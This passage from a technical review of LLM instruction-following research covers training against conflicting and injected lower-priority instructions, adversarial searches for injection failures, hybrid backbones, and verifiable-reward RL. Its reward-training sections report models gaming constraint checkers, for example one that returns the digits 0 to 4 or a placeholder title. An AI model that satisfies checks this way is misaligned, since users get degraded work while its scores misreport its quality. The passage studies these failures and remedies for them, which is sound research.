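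### Crossing the two routes

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) combined segment embeddings with training on conflicting instructions, then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Their hierarchy has five levels, from the platform's rules (level 0) down to tool output (level 4), which gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first with SFT and then on about 8,700 preference pairs.

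Their new loss changes DPO by requiring a larger gap between the chosen and rejected responses when the conflict is more serious. If a lower level $j$ tries to override a higher level $i$, the required extra margin is

$$\delta(i,j) = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

This gives 4.8 for tool output against the platform's rules and 0.3 for tool output against the user. A simpler "linear" version leaves out the last factor.

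| Version | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 33.2% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Linear margin, no segment embeddings | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Full margin | 83.8% | 5.7% |

Without segment embeddings, the share of conflicts that the model resolved fell by only 4 points, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that the model detected the prompt's special structure from the delimiters but couldn't identify which blocks to obey, so it defaulted to refusing. Removing the embeddings also raised the share of refusals on a separate benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous, from 46.5% to 73.5%. If the result holds up, the architecture helped mostly by reducing default refusals, and a study that scored only conflicts would have missed most of its benefit.

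The overall drop was 4 points, but the effect varied widely between pairs of levels. Without segment embeddings, accuracy fell from 66% to 23% when tool output conflicted with the user, but rose from 74% to 93% when the user conflicted with the developer.

The rise from 33.2% to 81.4% with ordinary DPO overstates what preference training taught the model about priorities, because the SFT version returned an empty response to about half of the conflict prompts, each of which counted as a failure. Among the prompts it did answer, it resolved about two thirds correctly. The team trained only one base model, with one seed per version, so a 4-point difference could be chance, though the change in refusals is far too large for that. They also had no SFT-only version without segment embeddings, which they would need to measure the interaction.

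Wu and colleagues tested all four combinations of training data and architecture. They trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instruction data and on a version with conflicts added, using either delimiters or segment embeddings with each. The table shows the average share of planted instructions that the model ignored in a version of the test where they appear in different positions than in the training data.

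| | Ordinary data | Data with conflicts | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 50.7 | 82.9 | +32.2 |
| Segment embeddings | 61.1 | 90.3 | +29.2 |
| Gain from architecture | +10.3 | +7.3 | |

The main effect is 30.7 points for the training data and 8.8 for the architecture. The two gains are roughly additive, since the interaction is −3.0, or about one standard error even before counting variation between training runs. AlpacaEval scores stayed within two points of each other across all four cells.

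In this comparison, one of the few direct ones, the gain from data was more than three times the gain from architecture. The comparison somewhat favored data, because Wu's team built the extra data to teach the behavior that the test measures, while the segment embeddings were a general aid. But it may also overstate the gain from architecture, because when Zverev's team ran this version of the test with ordinary data, they found no gain from segment embeddings (45.4% without them and 45.1% with them).

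Kariyappa and Suh got different results. They used either SFT or DPO to train three base models on conflicting instructions, and marked the source of each instruction with delimiters, segment embeddings or AIR. On fixed tests, every combination failed on at most 1% of prompts, which left the architecture almost no room to improve the results. They then ran a separate automated search against each model for text that would make it obey the wrong source. The table shows how often the search succeeded, averaged over the three base models.

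| Failure rate under search (%) | SFT on conflicts | DPO on conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 67.7 | 24.7 |
| Segment embeddings | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| AIR | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Switching from delimiters to AIR lowered the failure rate by 55 points after SFT and by 21.5 points after DPO. Switching from SFT to DPO lowered it by 43 points with delimiters but by only 9.5 with AIR. Each change helped more when the other was absent, so their ranking would depend on where a developer started. The comparison probably understates the benefit of DPO, since the search ran for 200 steps against the DPO models and 50 against the others. The two training methods also used different datasets, so the difference between SFT and DPO reflects both the data and the algorithm.

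AIR beat both alternatives in all six combinations of base model and training method, whereas segment embeddings did worse than delimiters on Llama-3.2-3B. Win rates on ordinary requests mostly held up, and the largest loss was 4.2%, on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. AIR's first results with Qwen were poor, so Kariyappa and Suh made the initial vectors five times larger for that model. They made the same change to segment embeddings, which is fair, although a value that suits AIR may not be the best one for the other method.

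The two grids suggest that training on examples of conflicts brings most of the benefit on ordinary tests, and that a better architecture adds protection when someone searches hard for a failure. Neither grid includes ASIDE. Zverev and colleagues propose combining their rotation with training on safety data, which would show whether ASIDE's gains remain once a model has been trained on conflicts.

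### Changing the output without retraining

Developers can also intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, here to strengthen obedience to the system message. *Who is In Charge?* reports that steering made models more compliant in general, but with whichever instruction, system or user, they may already have preferred. Even vectors in random directions raised compliance. On this evidence, steering doesn't restore the system message's priority over the user's.

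Contrastive decoding changes the probabilities of the next token. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) removes each source from the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the user's text has more influence than the system message, the method shifts the probabilities towards tokens that the system message makes more likely. Every response takes extra computation because the model has to process several versions of the prompt.

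With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decoding method raised accuracy on conflicting instructions from 23.2% to 51.4%, averaged over single-turn and multi-turn conversations. A model with segment embeddings scored 19.7%, or 45.8% with the decoding method added. That model was much worse than the original when instructions didn't conflict (39.0% against 66.0%). Its fine-tuning may have damaged instruction following in general, so the comparison is weak evidence about the architecture. On Qwen3-8B, the decoding method scored 42.8% on conflicts, below the 49.7% of a version trained by reinforcement learning on checkable conflicts. Using both gave 50.4%.

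## Evidence from released models with different backbones

The architecture changes for instruction priority leave most of the transformer unchanged. Developers can also replace part of the backbone, the main stack of layers that processes the text. Many recent open models use new backbones, mostly to save memory and computation on long texts. Released models with different backbones rarely share their training data, and the pair with the most similar data is Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.

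### How the backbones differ

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In full attention, the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and takes a weighted average of their values:

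$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} w_{ti}\,v_i, \qquad w_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j)}$$

The layer has to keep every key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

Linear attention keeps a single table of numbers $S$, whose size never changes:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

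This saves memory, but entries in the table can interfere with each other. Suppose keys have two coordinates and values are single numbers. The layer stores the number of bullets, 3, under the key $(1, 0)$ and an unrelated 7 under $(0, 1)$. The table is then $(3, 7)$, and the query $(1, 0)$ returns 3. If the layer then stores a 5 under $(0.6, 0.8)$, the table becomes $(6, 11)$ and the same query returns 6. Full attention can avoid this because the exponential exaggerates differences between scores. With the query $(10, 0)$, it puts 98% of the weight on the first token and returns 3.04. Lengthening the query doesn't help linear attention, which would return 60.

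Gated DeltaNet, a newer form of linear attention, erases old content under a key before it writes:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much old content the layer keeps and $\beta_t$ sets how completely it overwrites an entry. Both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the user asks for three bullets and then changes the number to five. If both requests have the key $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, the table goes from $(3, 7)$ to $(5, 7)$. Plain linear attention would add the two numbers and return 8.

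State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, but their update rule comes from dynamical systems theory. A hybrid backbone mixes linear attention or state-space layers with ordinary attention layers.

Mixture-of-experts layers change the feed-forward part instead. Each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, according to SGLang, which makes software for running models. Using experts doesn't directly change how a model retrieves earlier text. Developers can combine them with any kind of attention, and Kimi K3 uses linear attention in three of every four attention layers.

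### Copying, recall and changing instructions

Following an instruction often means using text from much earlier in the prompt. An instruction like "exactly three bullets" takes very little memory, so a fixed-size state could hold it through a long report. Copying a clause word for word is harder because the memory needed grows with the length of the clause. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) estimates that a typical linear attention state has about as much memory as full attention over 64 tokens. If the request comes after the report, a linear attention layer also has to compress the report before the prompt specifies which clause to copy.

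*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compared the two architectures mathematically on a simplified prediction task. The state-space models needed exponentially more width than softmax attention to reach the same rate of error when the model had to find the relevant earlier input by its content, but they needed less memory when it had to combine inputs according to their positions.

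Recurrent layers, which include linear attention and state-space layers, may have an advantage when instructions change repeatedly, a problem Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) call state tracking in *Olmo Hybrid*. For example, a user might label five sections of a report, swap the labels many times, and then ask for a summary of whichever section is now called A. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track arbitrarily many swaps before it starts writing. A suitable recurrent layer can, but its state is too small to hold the full text of the sections. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve a formal version of the combined problem, and small hybrids trained on it stayed accurate where transformers and pure recurrent models got worse. Most requests are much simpler, so the proof doesn't show how often the advantage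 would matter in ordinary use.

### Controlled pretraining comparisons

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models on text from the same web dataset. Half had 340 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, and half had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The team tested six kinds of linear attention, each alone and in hybrids with 3 to 24 linear layers per full-attention layer.

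The ratio of linear to full-attention layers barely affected general language ability. At 1.3 billion parameters, the transformer averaged 54.8% on six tests of language understanding and common sense, and the best version of each linear type averaged between 54.7% and 56.5%. Recall depended much more on the ratio. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts, the transformer scored about 42% and most models without full attention scored between 10% and 35%. Most hybrids with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones came close to the transformer or beat it. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, had almost no recall even as a hybrid.

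A developer who chose a backbone by its average language score could therefore miss a serious loss of recall. But Wang's team tested only pretrained models with contexts of 4,096 tokens, and they list instruction tuning as an open question. We also can't infer from a RULER score how often a model would follow an instruction such as "return exactly three bullets".

Other controlled comparisons also favor hybrids on pretraining measures. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that models combining Llama-style attention and Mamba layers predicted text better than models using either kind alone with the same data budget. Merrill and colleagues compared designs at seven sizes on identical data and found that the kind of recurrent layer also mattered. At about 1 billion parameters, their Gated DeltaNet hybrid had an average error of 0.669 bits per byte, against 0.682 for the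 transformer and 0.698 for a Mamba-2 hybrid (lower is better). Knowing that a backbone is a hybrid is therefore not enough to predict whether it will help. It is also unclear why some hybrids do better, because hybrids did about equally well when the team removed the feature of Gated DeltaNet that their theory links to state tracking.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model from Ai2, which also made Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, three quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in those layers instead and keeps full attention in the rest. When the prompt and answer together fit within 4,096 tokens, the sliding window covers all of the text, so the comparison is effectively between a full-attention model and a hybrid.

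The team then applied much of Olmo 3's post-training to Olmo Hybrid. They trained it first on long reasoning traces (Think SFT), then on direct answers (Instruct SFT), and finally on preference pairs with DPO. The table shows the scores after each stage.

| | IFEval: Olmo 3 | IFEval: Hybrid | IFBench: Olmo 3 | IFBench: Hybrid | AlpacaEval: Olmo 3 | AlpacaEval: Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
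| Think SFT | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| Instruct SFT | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 21.8 | 25.6 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid backbone made no consistent difference on IFEval. Olmo Hybrid was 2.5 points ahead after the first stage and 1.5 behind after the last, and the standard error of these differences is a little over 2 points. On IFBench, it scored 1.6 to 4.0 points higher at every stage. This is weak evidence of a real gain, because the standard error there is nearly 4 points and each checkpoint was trained further from the one before.

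The AlpacaEval gap is too large to be sampling error in the prompts. DPO raised Olmo 3's win rate by 21.5 points and Olmo Hybrid's by 30.7, so the hybrid's lead grew from 3.8 points to 13.0. On average, DPO added 26 points across the two models, and the hybrid backbone added about 8 points across the two stages. Again, how much the architecture contributed depended on the training that followed. But the judge may have been rewarding length or presentation, since scores on the constraint checkers did not improve comparably.

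Several other things changed along with the backbone:

| Stage | Other differences in Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The data mixture from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a different learning-rate schedule, slightly more parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and two fewer attention heads |
| Mid-training | More filtering of the data, twice the batch size, and a merge of two runs |
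| Long-context training | No explicit position encoding in the released model |
| Think SFT | Added examples of tool use, each repeated three times |
| Instruct SFT and DPO | None in the data |

Think SFT may also differ in another way. The *Olmo 3* report describes the final Think SFT checkpoint as a merge of two runs with different learning rates, while Merrill and colleagues list a single learning rate for Olmo Hybrid. None of these changes looks large, and early runs with the older pretraining mixture showed similar trends, but the changes could still easily account for a gap of one or two points on IFEval.

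The shared recipe also favored Olmo 3, because Ai2 had developed it for that model. After DPO, Olmo Hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on the knowledge test MMLU but 13.4 points behind on the mathematics test AIME 2024. Lambert, who worked on Olmo Hybrid, guesses in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the new base model is different enough to need examples from different teacher models. To test this, Ai2 would have to put equal effort into developing a recipe for each backbone, then train both models on both recipes.

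Olmo Hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless the team turned off some of the usual optimizations in the software that runs the model. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small rounding errors build up as the recurrent state updates. Storing the state at higher precision brought the scores back to a similar level. Someone who compared both models with default settings might therefore mistake a numerical problem for a weakness in the backbone.

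### Long prompts

IFEval prompts are short, but a hybrid should differ most from a transformer on long inputs. The base models' RULER scores are a closer test of that difference. Olmo 3 handles long texts by rescaling its position encoding, a method called YaRN. The team tried YaRN on Olmo Hybrid too, and also tried removing the position encoding altogether.

| RULER score by text length (tokens) | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
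|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, rescaled positions | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, rescaled positions | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, no position encoding | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

With the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 3 points lower than Olmo 3 at the shortest length and 6 points higher at the longest. The headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens also includes the change in position encoding, which added more than the backbone did. (Removing the encoding may only work this well in a hybrid, since the recurrent layers already carry information about order.)

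Models without any attention do far worse. Falcon Mamba has about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo Hybrid, but was trained on different data. Its score fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to zero at 64,000. Hybrids seem to avoid most of this loss. Merrill and colleagues also cite a 2024 NVIDIA comparison that included an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 hybrid as evidence that hybrids copy well in practice.

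RULER measures whether a model can find information. A model must do this to follow an instruction given much earlier in the text, but it may retrieve "exactly three bullets" and still write four. A better test would place IFEval's constraints at the start of a long report and score both Olmo models at several lengths. Ai2's StateBench, released in autumn 2026, is a step in this direction because it tests how well models track changing information across long documents. Targeted training helped recurrent and hybrid models handle longer texts, so the benefit of these backbones may partly depend on suitable data.

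### Other changes to the computation

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, tested a smaller change while keeping the data fixed. A standard transformer passes only the chosen token from one generation step to the input of the next. Their version also passes the final layer's internal vector, which contains much more information. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens and gave them all the same instruction tuning.

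The best setting of the new design scored 73.1% on GSM8K math problems, compared with 68.4% for the standard transformer. The new design used 50% more pretraining compute for the same number of tokens and processed each prompt twice. Scores on instruction-following benchmarks differed little. As with Olmo Hybrid, the architecture improved other abilities but didn't reliably improve how well the model followed explicit constraints.

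In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of equal compute when fine-tuned directly on single tasks, but gained more from instruction tuning. The effect of training therefore depended on the architecture. However, the tests mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, so the result concerns the general benefits of instruction tuning rather than the ability to meet constraints on length or format.

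Newer releases rarely allow such a comparison. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters whose SFT data included Olmo 3's reasoning examples. But it also included examples from NVIDIA's Nemotron data, and the base model was a different size from Olmo 3's, so a difference in IFEval scores between Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 couldn't be attributed to the mixture-of-experts architecture.

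The largest models are even harder to interpret. For Kimi K3, Moonshot changed the attention layers, the connections between layers, the experts, the training method and the data, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot credits these changes together with making training about 2.5 times as efficient. Its earlier paper, *Kimi Linear* (2025), reports that a hybrid attention model beat full attention in matched comparisons, including during reinforcement learning. Such comparisons are more informative than those between separate product releases.

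Collecting more released models wouldn't solve the problem. The ten base models in Merrill's main comparison were trained on 2 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, and most came from different developers with different data. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, catalogued 59 releases and rightly declined to credit any model's quality to its attention design.

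### What efficiency can buy

Most of these designs are meant to reduce the memory and computation a model needs. For a 32,000-token text, a full-attention layer with Olmo 3's dimensions needs 512 MiB of memory for its keys and values, while a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid needs about 1 MiB. Olmo Hybrid also reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer pretraining tokens.

Such savings matter for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many responses. For a run with 32,000-token responses, Merrill and colleagues project that generation would take 73,800 GPU-hours for Olmo 3 and 44,200 for Olmo Hybrid, or 58,900 with the slower settings that keep the hybrid numerically stable. At those settings, the hybrid's run would take longer than Olmo 3's but use 64 GPUs instead of 96. Lambert was more pessimistic in his article, writing that the slowdown cancelled the gain and that the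 software would need several more months of work.

A developer can use the compute saved by an efficient backbone to improve instruction following, even if the backbone itself has no effect on it. Suppose a model returns exactly three bullets 80% of the time when asked. If the developer generates two answers and has a program choose one that passes, the success rate rises to $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$, provided the failures are independent. The developer could also run more reinforcement learning or fit a longer handbook into the prompt. These gains would come from the extra compute, so a developer with a larger budget could get them with an ordinary transformer.

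*On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports faster text generation with no clear change in instruction-following. It compares four ways of predicting upcoming tokens, three of which draft several tokens at once, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 15,011 examples with each. The fastest, Medusa, generated 16% more tokens per second than ordinary prediction but passed 375 of IFEval's 541 prompts, compared with 380. The paper's own method passed about 392 and was 10% faster than ordinary prediction. Each method was evaluated only once, so differences of 5 or 12 prompts could be due to chance.

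## Experiments that change the reward signal

A developer can also keep the architecture fixed and change what scores the responses. Scoring them with a program has produced some of the largest gains on constraint tests. However, those gains depend heavily on the training prompts, and this method has often lowered response quality.

### How a program scores a response

The developer takes an ordinary request, attaches one or more constraints, and writes a short function to check each one. In IF-RLVR, the version by Pyatkin and colleagues, the reward for a response is a weighted sum of the checks:

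$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,w_i\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets constraint $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the developer sets the multiplier $m_i$ and the weight $w_i$. Suppose the prompt is "Summarize this report in exactly three bullets, in at most 60 words, without commas." A response with three bullets, 48 words and one comma passes two checks and fails the third. If every multiplier and weight is 1, its reward is $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$.

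Suppose four responses to this prompt earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. GRPO converts these to +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so it neither reinforces nor discourages the response with the stray comma. If all four had earned the same reward, every value would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. GRPO therefore needs prompts on which the model's responses earn different rewards.

### IF-RLVR

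Pyatkin's team attached constraints to requests from Tülu 3's SFT data, using IFEval's 25 constraint templates and 29 new ones. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its DPO stage, they raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gain is better evidence of a general improvement, because the training data included IFEval's templates but none of IFBench's. The pass rate rose from 7% to 48% on word-manipulation constraints, but only from 45% to 53% on counting constraints.

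The team also trained post-trained models from two other families.

| | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

Before the reward training, the three models' IFBench scores were up to 14.6 points apart. Afterward, they were within 1.3 points of each other. On IFEval, OLMo 2 stayed far behind the other two. The same reward training can nearly close a gap between two released models on one test but not on another, which is one more reason not to attribute such gaps to architecture.

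### Data choices inside the reward method

In several further experiments, Pyatkin's team kept the reward and the algorithm the same and varied only the prompts. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Adding more of IFEval's templates to the 29 new ones helped on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench. Leaving out all the length constraints or all the keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or detectable formats barely lowered them.

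The numbers in the constraints also mattered. Models trained only on a different range from the test's (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20) did worse than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as models trained on the test's own range, or better.

The largest of these effects came from the layout of the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on single-turn IFBench after training on single-turn prompts, 34.7 after training on conversations where the constraint arrives in a later turn, and 54.8 after training on a mixture. That 20-point range is wider than the 14.6 points the model gained from single-turn training. A developer who adopts verifiable rewards still has to choose the training data, and that choice can matter as much as the reward.

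### DPO and GRPO on the same constraints

A constraint checker can also produce preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin's team collected responses from five models and paired responses that met every constraint with responses that broke at least one. They then trained the same starting models on the same 31,751 prompts with either DPO or GRPO.

| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
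| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval. On IFBench it led by only 3.4 and 1.3 points, and the standard error of each difference is nearly 4 points. GRPO clearly improved performance more on the trained constraints, but its advantage on unfamiliar ones is uncertain.

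Building the pairs also limited which prompts could be used, because the five models met all of a prompt's constraints only 6% to 26% of the time. Of the cases they got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five, so the usable prompts were mostly easy. GRPO scored 30.6 on IFBench with these prompts, while the main recipe scored 44.6 from the same starting model. The runs may also have differed in length, but the 14-point gap suggests that the choice of prompts affected performance on new constraints more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

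### What the checker leaves out

IF-RLVR made Tülu 3 a worse general assistant. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, although its scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell by only one to two points. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* helps separate the quality lost by obeying awkward constraints from the damage done by training. The researchers used constraint rewards to train two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. Average IFBench accuracy rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where a model had met the constraints both before and after training, so obeying the constraints can't alone explain the drop.

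The problem also appears in released models. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints compared, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the one after DPO but gave worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.3 out of 10 for quality on one request without added constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.0.

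**Adding a preference reward.** Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore quality by combining the checker with a reward model. If $V$ is the checker's reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. If each check is worth one point, a good summary that misses one of three constraints earns 3, while a poor summary that meets all three earns 2.5. The formula can therefore reward quality more than full compliance. After 1,100 training steps, the AlpacaEval win rate was 31.6%, close to where it started. The IFEval score was 86.1, still 5 points above the starting model's, but the IFBench score was only 30, so the remedy erased about three quarters of the gain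 on new constraints.

**Checking the answer against the request alone.** A newer remedy, CALIF, needs no reward model. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the response. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

A checker approximates the first factor, whether the response meets the constraints, but doesn't measure the second, how plausible the response is as an answer to the request. CALIF estimates the second factor as the average log-probability that the frozen starting model assigns to the response's tokens, given only the request. Before training, the same model writes one response to the full prompt, which sets a lower limit on this average, and one to the request without constraints, which sets an upper limit. A response between the limits that passes at least one check earns a small bonus, and a response above the upper limit earns nothing.

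The upper limit prevents a new way of cheating, as the results for Qwen3-1.7B show.

| Reward | IFBench | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 |
| Checker, strong KL penalty | 23.0 | 3.98 |
| Checker plus a bonus for likelihood, no limits | 36.8 | 1.91 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 |

With the checker alone, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved quality only by preventing almost all of the improvement. With an unlimited likelihood bonus, the model wrote long, repetitive responses, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. CALIF avoided both problems but gained much less on IFBench.

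Averaged over all five configurations, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and achieved about 43% of the checker's IFBench gain. On tests with rubrics, which cover more than the trained constraints, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the plain checker did so in only 14. Much of the checker's IFBench gain therefore doesn't seem to help with broader requests.

### Constraints that need a judge

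Code cannot reliably check whether a summary has a friendly tone, so *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else. Each gives a score of 1 if the response meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. If a prompt asked for a friendly summary in three bullets, a response with three bullets in the wrong tone would earn 0.5.

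The team made 22,000 training prompts by having a model describe constraints that an existing response already satisfied. This kept most combinations of constraints realistic. Each prompt had 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints needed the judge to evaluate them.

Starting from Tülu 3 8B after SFT, VerIF raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 7.9% to 22.0%. Pyatkin's team saw the win rate fall, but they started from the stronger DPO model and ended at almost the same rate (21.3%). Tülu 3's own preference and reinforcement learning stages raised the SFT model's win rate to 39.9% in Peng's evaluation. VerIF's results are good evidence that reward training can improve an SFT model on both benchmarks, but not that it can replace preference training.

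Peng's team also removed or replaced parts of the reward. CFBench is a test with a wide range of constraint types.

| What the reward covers | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Only constraints checked by code | 74.7 | 59 |
| Only constraints that need the judge | 76.2 | 73 |
| All constraints, scored by the judge | 81.7 | 70 |
| All constraints, code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 72 |
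| All constraints, code and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 71 |

Rewarding only what code can check lowered the CFBench score, much as it lowered quality in the other experiments. Replacing QwQ-32B with a larger model that doesn't reason before answering lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. This drop is odd because code checked the length, format and keyword constraints in both versions. Some of it may be variation between runs.

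Judging with QwQ-32B took about 80% of the time in each training step, even on eight processors. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate QwQ-32B. This smaller judge needed only one processor and still brought the model to 80.0 on IFEval.

### Choosing prompts and detecting shortcuts

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, put more effort into controlling the difficulty of the prompts. One model adds constraints to a prompt, along with ways to check them, and a second model attempts the prompt several times. If the second model succeeds too often, the first adds more constraints. If the second almost always fails, the constraints may contradict each other, so the first starts again. This produced 3,625 training prompts.

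The reward is 1 only if the response passes the code checks, meets a judge's criteria, and passes IntentCheck, in which a judge decides whether the response does what the user wanted. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.6 to 83.7 on IFEval and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 79.5 to 87.4. Average scores on 12 general tests barely changed. The team then changed one part at a time for the 7B model.

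| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.7 |
| No filter for difficulty | 79.1 |
| Mathematics, logic and code prompts left in | 79.3 |
| One broad question to the judge instead of a checklist | 79.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge instead of 32 billion | 81.9 |

Each of the two data filters accounted for more than 4 points of the 11-point gain, while the larger judge accounted for less than 2. These results are some of the clearest evidence that cleaning and selecting prompts still matters when the reward comes from checks rather than example responses.

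To measure cheating, the researchers wrote trap prompts and kept them out of training. In one, the task is to write a blog title in double angle brackets, and returning only the placeholder word "title" in brackets counts as a shortcut. Adding IntentCheck lowered the rate of such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. With code checks alone, the rate rose as high as 66% during training. The model trained without IntentCheck took more shortcuts but scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0.

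DPO failed on these prompts, with an IFEval score of 71.5. But DPO needs both a passing and a failing response to each prompt, and only a fifth of the prompts yielded both, even with 64 attempts each. That left roughly 730 prompts, so the result mainly shows that DPO is a poor fit for a small set of hard prompts.

GOLF, Huang and colleagues' method, uses written criticism to try to learn from hard prompts instead of discarding them. The criticism here comes from failed checks, and when the original responses earn little reward, a successful revision is added to their group. The team first removed conflicting or low-quality prompts from Pyatkin's training data, leaving 3,798. Ordinary GRPO on these prompts raised Qwen3-8B's IFBench score from 27.0 to 35.7, and GOLF raised it to 38.3. The extra 2.6 points are about the size of the standard error, though GOLF also beat GRPO on IFEval and with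 a smaller model.

### Checklists and rubrics

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists of yes-or-no questions with other reward signals under fairly equal conditions. Every version is trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, using the same pool of real user prompts. The reward signal determines which of two responses is better and which 40% of pairs differ enough to keep, so changing it also changes the data selection.

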